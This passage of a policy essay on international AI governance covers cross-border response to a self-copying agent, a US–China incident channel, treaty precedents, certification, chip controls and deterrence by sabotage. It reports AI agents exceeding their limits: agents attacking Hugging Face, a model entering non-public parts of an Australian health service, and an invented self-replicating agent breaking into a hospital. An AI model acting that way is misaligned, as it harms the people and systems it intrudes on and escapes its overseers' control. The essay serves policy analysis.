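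A proper investigation needs evidence from everyone involved. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research independently investigated how the agents had organised themselves. But Simon notes that other researchers still cannot see the agents' full transcripts and have to rely on published selections. Gomez and colleagues recommend aviation as a model because international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, which encourages people to admit mistakes. This approach would be harder to apply to AI companies that already face lawsuits and possible fines over the same events.

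### An invented case in three countries

Suppose someone releases a self-copying agent built on an open-weight model and then disappears. One copy runs on a rented server in Belgium, another in a US data centre, and a third on a hacked computer in Country C. Country C has no authority responsible for AI, and its small cyber-response team works only during office hours. The agent breaks into a hospital in Ghent. The times below are invented.

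| Hour | What happens | Whom officials can call | Where the response stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital finds an intruder and disconnects its servers | The hospital calls Belgium's cyber-response team | Nobody knows that the intruder is an AI agent |
| 3 | The Belgian team traces the traffic to all three countries | It calls the Belgian hosting company and the teams abroad, while police contact the FBI | The foreign teams have no duty to act |
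| 5 | The hosting company ends the rental and keeps the data | The Belgian team tells the EU's AI Office, which can question the model's developer | The developer cannot recall the copies |
| 8 | The US cloud company closes the account | CISA, the US cyber agency, warns the company, and the FBI can go to a judge if it refuses | Without a court order, the company has to cooperate voluntarily |
| 8 | Nobody answers in Country C | Belgium leaves a message with the team and contacts the embassy | The offices are closed |
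| 20 | The team in Country C opens | It asks internet providers to disconnect the hacked machines, and police can go to a judge | The team can ask but not order |

By hour 8, the response has worked fairly well in Belgium and the United States, but it then loses 12 hours in Country C. In the trial by Air and colleagues, an agent spread from Canada to three other countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If each copy in the invented case made just one more copy at that interval, one copy at hour 8 would become about 22 by hour 20, and nearly 500 after a full day without an answer. Real machines should be harder to break into than the deliberately vulnerable ones in the trial, but the delay would still give the agent time to return to Belgium and the United States.

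The reporting deadlines would not help much. EU cybersecurity law gives the hospital 24 hours to send an early warning. The duty to pass warnings on covers other EU countries, but not the United States or Country C. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But the developer of a downloaded model may not know about the attack.

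Belgian or American officials might be able to disable the machines in Country C remotely, but doing so without that country's consent could violate its sovereignty, and its government might mistake the intrusion for another attack. Country C could solve most of the problem by having someone in its cyber-response team on call at night, with the legal power to have a dangerous machine disconnected for a short time, subject to later review by a judge. It would not need to create an AI authority.

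### A US–Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have the most important relationship for AI emergencies, but they have barely any procedure for handling one together. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to start a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese government's version of the agreement still calls it AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

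The two governments have published even less about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

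Experts disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. In June 2026 an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, apparently without reaching individual patients' records. A similar intrusion in China would again raise the question of whether to send an alert.

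Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts, but many would come too late to prevent harm. Triolo's would give earlier warning but could fill the channel with reports of minor break-ins. A short list of events that always require an alert, like the one Gomez and colleagues propose, would be a reasonable compromise. It should include any autonomous attack that the other government could mistake for a deliberate one. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* (Tom's Hardware) reports that preventing such mistakes was one aim of the original proposal.

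Triolo points out that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, so Washington could learn of an incident too late to warn Beijing. Mistrust is another obstacle. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that an alert could reveal what a country's models can do, and that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models.

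Hotlines can also fail when relations are worst. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the countries agreed to restore it, but little contact followed, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Technical staff who talk regularly about minor incidents might be more able to keep working together during a political dispute, which is a good reason not to reserve the AI channel for catastrophes.

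### The 1986 nuclear convention

Gomez and colleagues list the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident as a precedent for AI. The Soviet Union publicly acknowledged the Chernobyl accident more than two days after it happened, and only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later. It requires a country to notify others promptly, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of an accident that could release dangerous radiation across a border. Each country must also keep a contact point available day and night.

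More than 120 countries have joined the convention, including the United States, Russia and China. It shows that rivals can agree on a narrow duty to warn each other, even during the Cold War. But it has no penalties, and each government decides for itself whether an accident is serious enough to report. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which many scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source. The levels abroad were too low to endanger health, so the duty may not have applied, but neighbouring countries never got an agreed explanation.

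An AI convention would be harder to apply. A government knows where its reactors are and who runs them, whereas the government of Country C didn't know that an agent was running on its territory. Other countries can measure radiation and often calculate where it came from, but tracing an agent's traffic may lead only to another victim. A radioactive cloud takes hours or days to reach a neighbouring country, while an agent can connect to computers there immediately. A duty to notify would therefore have to apply to the country that discovers an attack, not only the one where it began.

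The nuclear convention also lets countries decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The major powers would probably not join an AI agreement without a similar exception for military AI, but that exception would exclude some of the systems most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding.

The World Health Organization's rules on disease may be a closer model. Countries must report even one case of smallpox or a new human influenza. Like a disease, a self-copying agent can turn up far from where it started, and a warning is most useful while there are few copies.

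### Exercises

Governments can find many of these problems by running exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. This was useful practice for the US government, but it couldn't test whether other countries would answer a call or agree to disconnect a server, because every participant represented the United States.

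*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses emergency exercises with AI scenarios as one measure of how well prepared a government is, along with emergency plans, coordination between agencies and reviews of past incidents. Joint exercises between countries could start with a much simpler scenario than a global crisis. Each cyber-response team could call the others at night, ask them to disconnect a test server and record how long it took. This test would have shown, before the hospital attack, that nobody in Country C answered the phone at night.

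## Redrawing the rules and bringing in states that stay out

After an incident, officials often find a gap in the law that their own legislature could close. A legislature can revise compute thresholds on a schedule, regulate models by what they can do, attach duties to the company instead of the model, or make duties apply before release. Each change closes one or two of the five ways a system can fall outside the rules but gives developers a new way to avoid them.

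### Repairs that one legislature can make

| Repair | What it closes | Main cost | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds revised on a schedule | Below a threshold | Each cut brings in smaller companies and universities | Developers can publish a model before the next cut |
| Capability triggers | Below a threshold | Expert testing of many harmless models | A developer that tests badly finds nothing to report |
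| Duties for the company | Exempt by text, and partly below a threshold | Paperwork for large companies' harmless projects | Small companies with powerful models |
| Duties before release | Exempt by text, and partly hidden | Slower experiments, and more trade secrets in government files | Developers can train abroad and never sell in the country |

A fixed threshold goes out of date because developers need less computing each year to reach the same ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched by one below the EU's threshold in a little over two years, and by one trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP in just over four. California would have to cut its threshold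 by two thirds every year to keep covering models of that ability. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $140 million today and $1.4 million in four years, when many universities and start-ups could afford it.

Legislators therefore have to decide what a threshold is for. They have to lower it over time if it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, but raise it as the largest training runs grow if it is meant to catch only the few most advanced models. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold without a new law. In California, a state department will only recommend changes each year, leaving the decision to the legislature. Legislatures could copy a faster procedure from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse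 after 30 days unless the leading governments approved it.

Most countries have no numerical trigger to revise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define general-purpose AI in some way, but only the EU and South Korea combine the definition with a numerical trigger.

A capability trigger would apply the strict duties to any model that passed a defined test, such as breaking into a realistic company network without help. It would cover the invented European model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP without waiting for the Commission to designate it. But if developers run the test themselves, those that expect their model to pass have little reason to test thoroughly. The result can also change later, because a new way of prompting can make an old model perform much better. The best rule would probably require developers to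 allow independent testing of any model above a low compute threshold, and apply the strict duties to the models that pass.

Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating frontier companies instead of individual models. Suppose a company trains ten models in a year with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. No single model reaches California's threshold, but the total of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would bring the company under a rule based on its yearly computing. Such a rule could also have covered OpenAI's research model in July 2026, regardless of whether OpenAI had placed it on the market. It would still not cover the six-person firm that removes a powerful model's safeguards. Large companies might also move risky projects into separate firms, so the law would have to count affiliates together, as California's revenue test does.

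*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a strict version of duties before release. A developer would need a licence for any model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to tell its regulator about the training method, data and hardware before training began. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. This would make hidden projects harder to run, because a developer without a licence would need either its own chips or a data centre willing to break the law.

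Duties of this kind make it more important where developers train their systems. If the EU adopted one, a developer with no plans to sell in Europe might train elsewhere.

Some of these fixes would also meet more political resistance than others. CSIS finds that the most demanding US state proposals on frontier AI failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This suggests legislators could pass a requirement to notify a regulator before training, but would struggle to pass a licensing requirement.

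These repairs don't identify unknown operators or reach developers in countries that want no rules. Reaching those developers requires an agreement between governments.

### The incentive to stay out

A country that stays out of an agreement still gets much of the safety that others pay for, and it may attract companies that want lighter rules. Suppose that joining costs a country $10 billion over ten years in compliance and lost business, while its own restraint gives it safety worth $4 billion. Restraint by all the other countries gives it safety worth another $20 billion, whether or not it joins. If it stays out while all the others restrain their developers, it also gains $6 billion from companies that move there. These invented figures give the following results, in billions of dollars.

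| | Everyone else joins | Nobody else joins |
|---|---|---|
| The country joins | 20 + 4 − 10 = 14 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| The country stays out | 20 + 6 = 26 | 0 |

Staying out is better in both columns, by $12 billion if everyone else joins and by $6 billion if nobody does. If every country reasons this way, none joins and each gets nothing, although each would have got $14 billion under a full agreement.

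Once everyone else has joined, the country will join only if penalties for outsiders and benefits for members together exceed $12 billion. A penalty of $8 billion would not be enough, because staying out would still be worth $18 billion and joining only $14 billion. If members also offered access to shared computing worth $5 billion, joining would be worth $19 billion and the country would join.

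The size of a penalty also depends on how many members impose it. Suppose losing access to every foreign market would cost the country $30 billion, and that both this penalty and the gain from relocating companies grow in proportion to the members' share of those markets. When members make up 10% of the markets, staying out saves the country $6.6 billion and costs it $3 billion. When they make up half, it saves $9 billion and costs $15 billion. The savings and the penalty are equal at 25%. Below that share, members have a reason to leave, and above it each new member gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join.

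Trade penalties have less effect on a government that hopes AI will make it dominant. If the country saw a 5% chance of gaining an advantage worth $1 trillion, staying out would be worth another $50 billion, and the penalty would have to exceed $62 billion. If it also saw a 3% chance that the attempt would cause a disaster costing it $2 trillion, the expected loss of $60 billion would lower the necessary penalty to $2 billion. A government's beliefs about the danger can therefore affect its decision more than trade penalties do.

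### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have overcome this kind of incentive before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country outside it could have benefited from the protection while selling chemicals that members had given up. Article 4 of the protocol removed much of that gain by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the original controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that showed it kept to the same limits could trade as though it had joined.

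Members combined these penalties with help for poorer countries, which had ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 governments also created a fund to cover these countries' additional costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in September 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. It is hard to say how much of this the trade restrictions caused, because chemical companies were developing substitutes at the same time and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had made the danger easier to see. But the restrictions did make staying out a poor commercial strategy, which is what the payoff example requires.

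AI is harder to control through trade than CFCs. A laboratory can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but nobody can tell from a finished car whether its designers used an unlicensed AI model. The Montreal Protocol's members had a similar problem with products made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They considered banning these imports too, but decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. Most goods made with AI are more like these electronics than the refrigerator. AI services and model weights can also cross a border without passing through customs.

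Ozone loss built up over decades, so a country that joined five years late did limited damage, but a single dangerous AI model could harm many countries at once. The United States and the European Community, the largest producers of CFCs, were among the first to sign the ozone treaty. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, is not seeking a comparable agreement on AI. A chemical company could replace CFCs with another product, but a frontier AI developer has no obvious substitute to sell if governments prohibit more capable models.

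### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose a system much like the protocol's. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that adopted and enforced them. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. A country that stayed out could keep its own rules but would lose customers and suppliers.

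The organisation would judge each country's laws and how well it enforced them, much as the Financial Action Task Force rates countries on money laundering. Companies would answer to their own national regulators and the organisation would not normally inspect them, so the United States would not have to show its laboratories' secrets to foreign inspectors. The scheme covers only civilian AI, on the grounds that military agreements would take much longer.

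Sanctions often fail because each government would rather others bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making trade restrictions a condition of certification. A certified country that kept buying from a holdout could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to agree collectively to stop it rather than to start it. They admit that this could make the system fragile, because if a few large markets left, others might follow.

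As of December 2026, the United States would probably fail certification, because no federal law requires it to supervise frontier developers. Members would then have to refuse products built on GPT, Claude or Gemini, which would hurt them at least as much as it hurt the United States. The proposal works much better against a small haven such as Argentina, whose companies would need foreign chips and customers.

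A modest first standard could avoid some of this difficulty. CSIS finds that US state laws and international frameworks repeatedly include four measures: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk reduction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that nearly all the jurisdictions address the same subjects but differ on most other things, including which models to cover. An organisation could start with the shared requirements and leave licensing for later. It would then certify practices fairly close to what large developers already do, so the safety benefit would be smaller.

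### A club of chip suppliers

Controlling chips is easier than tracing AI through a supply chain, because chips are physical objects made in very few factories. A club that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could refuse to supply a holdout with chips or the machines to make them, and could stop it from renting chips in members' data centres. A small group could set this up faster than a global organisation. Trager and colleagues add that aligned countries would trust one another with more technical information, but that countries left out of the negotiations would see the rules as less legitimate.

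A holdout would keep the chips it already had until they wore out. If it owned 100,000 H100s and lost 10% of them each year, it would have about 59,000 after five years. But if the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, those 59,000 chips could then do work that would take about 14 million H100s today. Refusing to sell the holdout more chips would keep it behind better-equipped countries, but wouldn't stop its AI from passing a fixed level of danger.

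The club would therefore also have to slow research, and chip controls do that poorly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team cites an early study of recent advances in AI methods. Researchers had developed and tested about two thirds of those advances with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide.

The other difficulty is China. A club that excluded it would mostly be an extension of current US export controls, and would give Huawei a strong reason to make more AI chips. If China joined, the club could put strong pressure on almost any remaining holdout. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies were all members, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced AI hardware.

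### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no one could train a similar model from scratch. The halt might last for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

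The treaty needs nearly every country to join. By the paper's estimate, a halt by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and Sebastian Raschka's newer calculation suggests it might be closer to three months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, a developer elsewhere would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

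The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes starting with an offer to countries that stay out. Members would share access to supervised computing for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. A country that refused would get no new AI chips or chipmaking equipment and could not sell its AI services to members. Members would also make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or work on prohibited research there, because a few leading researchers might otherwise move.

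If a state that stayed out still worked towards superintelligence, members would normally try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft permits hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. A government that used force would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or use the operation to change the regime.

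A country that left the treaty would still face limits on building AI. It would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. After that, other members could treat it like any other holdout. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the warning from North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

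The legal basis for using force is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and many governments would reject a pre-emptive strike on those grounds. Members would also promise not to treat such strikes as acts of aggression, but a state that stays out would not have made that promise.

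### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative that needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025): any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into a permanent advantage. The original paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

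This design doesn't depend on states joining, so it has no holdouts. Any state that tries to build a dominant AI becomes a target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible steps ranging from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or parts of the chip supply chain. If the threat works, governments restrain their own developers to avoid an attack, so nobody has to carry one out.

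The threat has to be believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique, argues that it is not, because neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. Each side also has to know how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. A government that underestimated a rival would act too late, and one that overestimated it might attack a harmless project.

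*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that this kind of deterrence works only if the major powers already believe in it. A government that had not accepted its logic might treat sabotage of a data centre as an ordinary act of war. The paper also predicts that any such standoff will be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep making dangerous projects easier.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to compare an AI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if πV is greater than (1 − π)D + I, where V is the value of winning, π is the chance of success, D is the damage if the attempt fails and I is the cost of trying. With π = 0.5, D = 1,000 and I = 10, V would have to exceed 1,020. The threat of retaliation deters a first strike by making D very large.

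In an AI race, a state that holds back suffers the same damage, D, if its rival loses control of a superintelligence it builds as it would if it lost control of its own. If the rival would try with the same chance of success when the state holds back, D counts equally against racing and waiting and cancels out. Racing is then worthwhile whenever πV exceeds I, so V only has to be above 20, however large D is.

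That is a serious problem for the nuclear analogy, but only if the rival goes ahead. If holding back meant nobody built the system, D would again count against racing. A treaty is meant to create that situation through inspections, and MAIM through fear. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would be tempted to use sabotage anyway, and that agreed measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. This is a good reason to tell rivals in advance which projects would provoke a response, but a weaker reason to prefer sabotage to inspections, which can show that a suspicion is mistaken before anyone acts on it.

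### Who would hold the power, and who would pay

The proposed halt would concentrate power in the United States and China. They would be the initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each would have a veto because the council would decide by consensus. Either could even block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in its own country, although each would still use its own intelligence services to monitor the other. The remaining countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

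Domestic monitoring of chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence if it obeyed anyone. They also argue that international control and narrowly defined powers would limit abuse. The comparison is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that it is close would be accepting new surveillance powers to prevent an uncertain danger. Certification, as Trager and colleagues propose it, would spread power more widely, because countries without frontier developers would sit on the governing board and national regulators would monitor companies.

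Poorer countries with no objection to the rules could still lose access to AI because they lack staff. If a small country had to spend $20 million a year on a regulator to protect $10 million a year in AI trade, it would make sense for it to stay out. Trager and colleagues would let such a country ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, and they expect this to cost less than a new national agency. The MIRI proposal offers shared computing and help with costs, but neither plan has a fund like the Montreal Protocol's. Without such a fund, the rule would mostly punish countries that don't have the reckless developers it is meant for.

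The danger of escalation is greatest for the halt and for MAIM. The MIRI Technical Governance Team imagines leaders warning a holdout that they would destroy its AI infrastructure even at the risk of military retaliation. It replies to critics that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would regard this as self-defence. But the threatened country might not share that belief, and it might have nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* points out that an uncontrolled race also raises the risk of war. The danger of a halt or MAIM should therefore be weighed against the danger of a race, and in either situation sanctions and chip controls are much safer than strikes.

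### Whether the major powers would agree

Many people think the United States and China will never accept serious limits. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and expect leaders to go further once they understand the risk. Trager and colleagues would let a smaller group of states start and admit others later. Better verification technology could remove one obstacle, but it would not give either country a reason to want the rules.

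The United States is willing to talk about AI but wants to keep its lead. The White House summary of the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the new dialogue with China as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and includes no limit on AI development. Rediff reported that after the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. At the UN in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

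China is more favourable to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, partly as a way to give developing countries better access to AI. According to the Chinese government, Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That position is compatible with a safety agreement, but China has not offered to stop training more capable models. It would also have good reason to distrust a chip club led by the United States, which is restricting China's access to chips.

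In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on civilian AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Neither body can inspect a data centre, certify a country or impose a penalty. Only the Security Council could order binding sanctions, and the United States and China each have a veto there.

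For now, the United States and China are more likely to agree on narrow measures that don't change either country's position in the AI race, such as warnings about incidents and human control of nuclear weapons. Other governments could start a certification scheme without them, using the EU's large market to attract members. But most of the models they want to regulate would still come from the United States and China, so a small group would do better to start with shared standards and mutual help, and add trade restrictions only when it has enough members for the threat to work.
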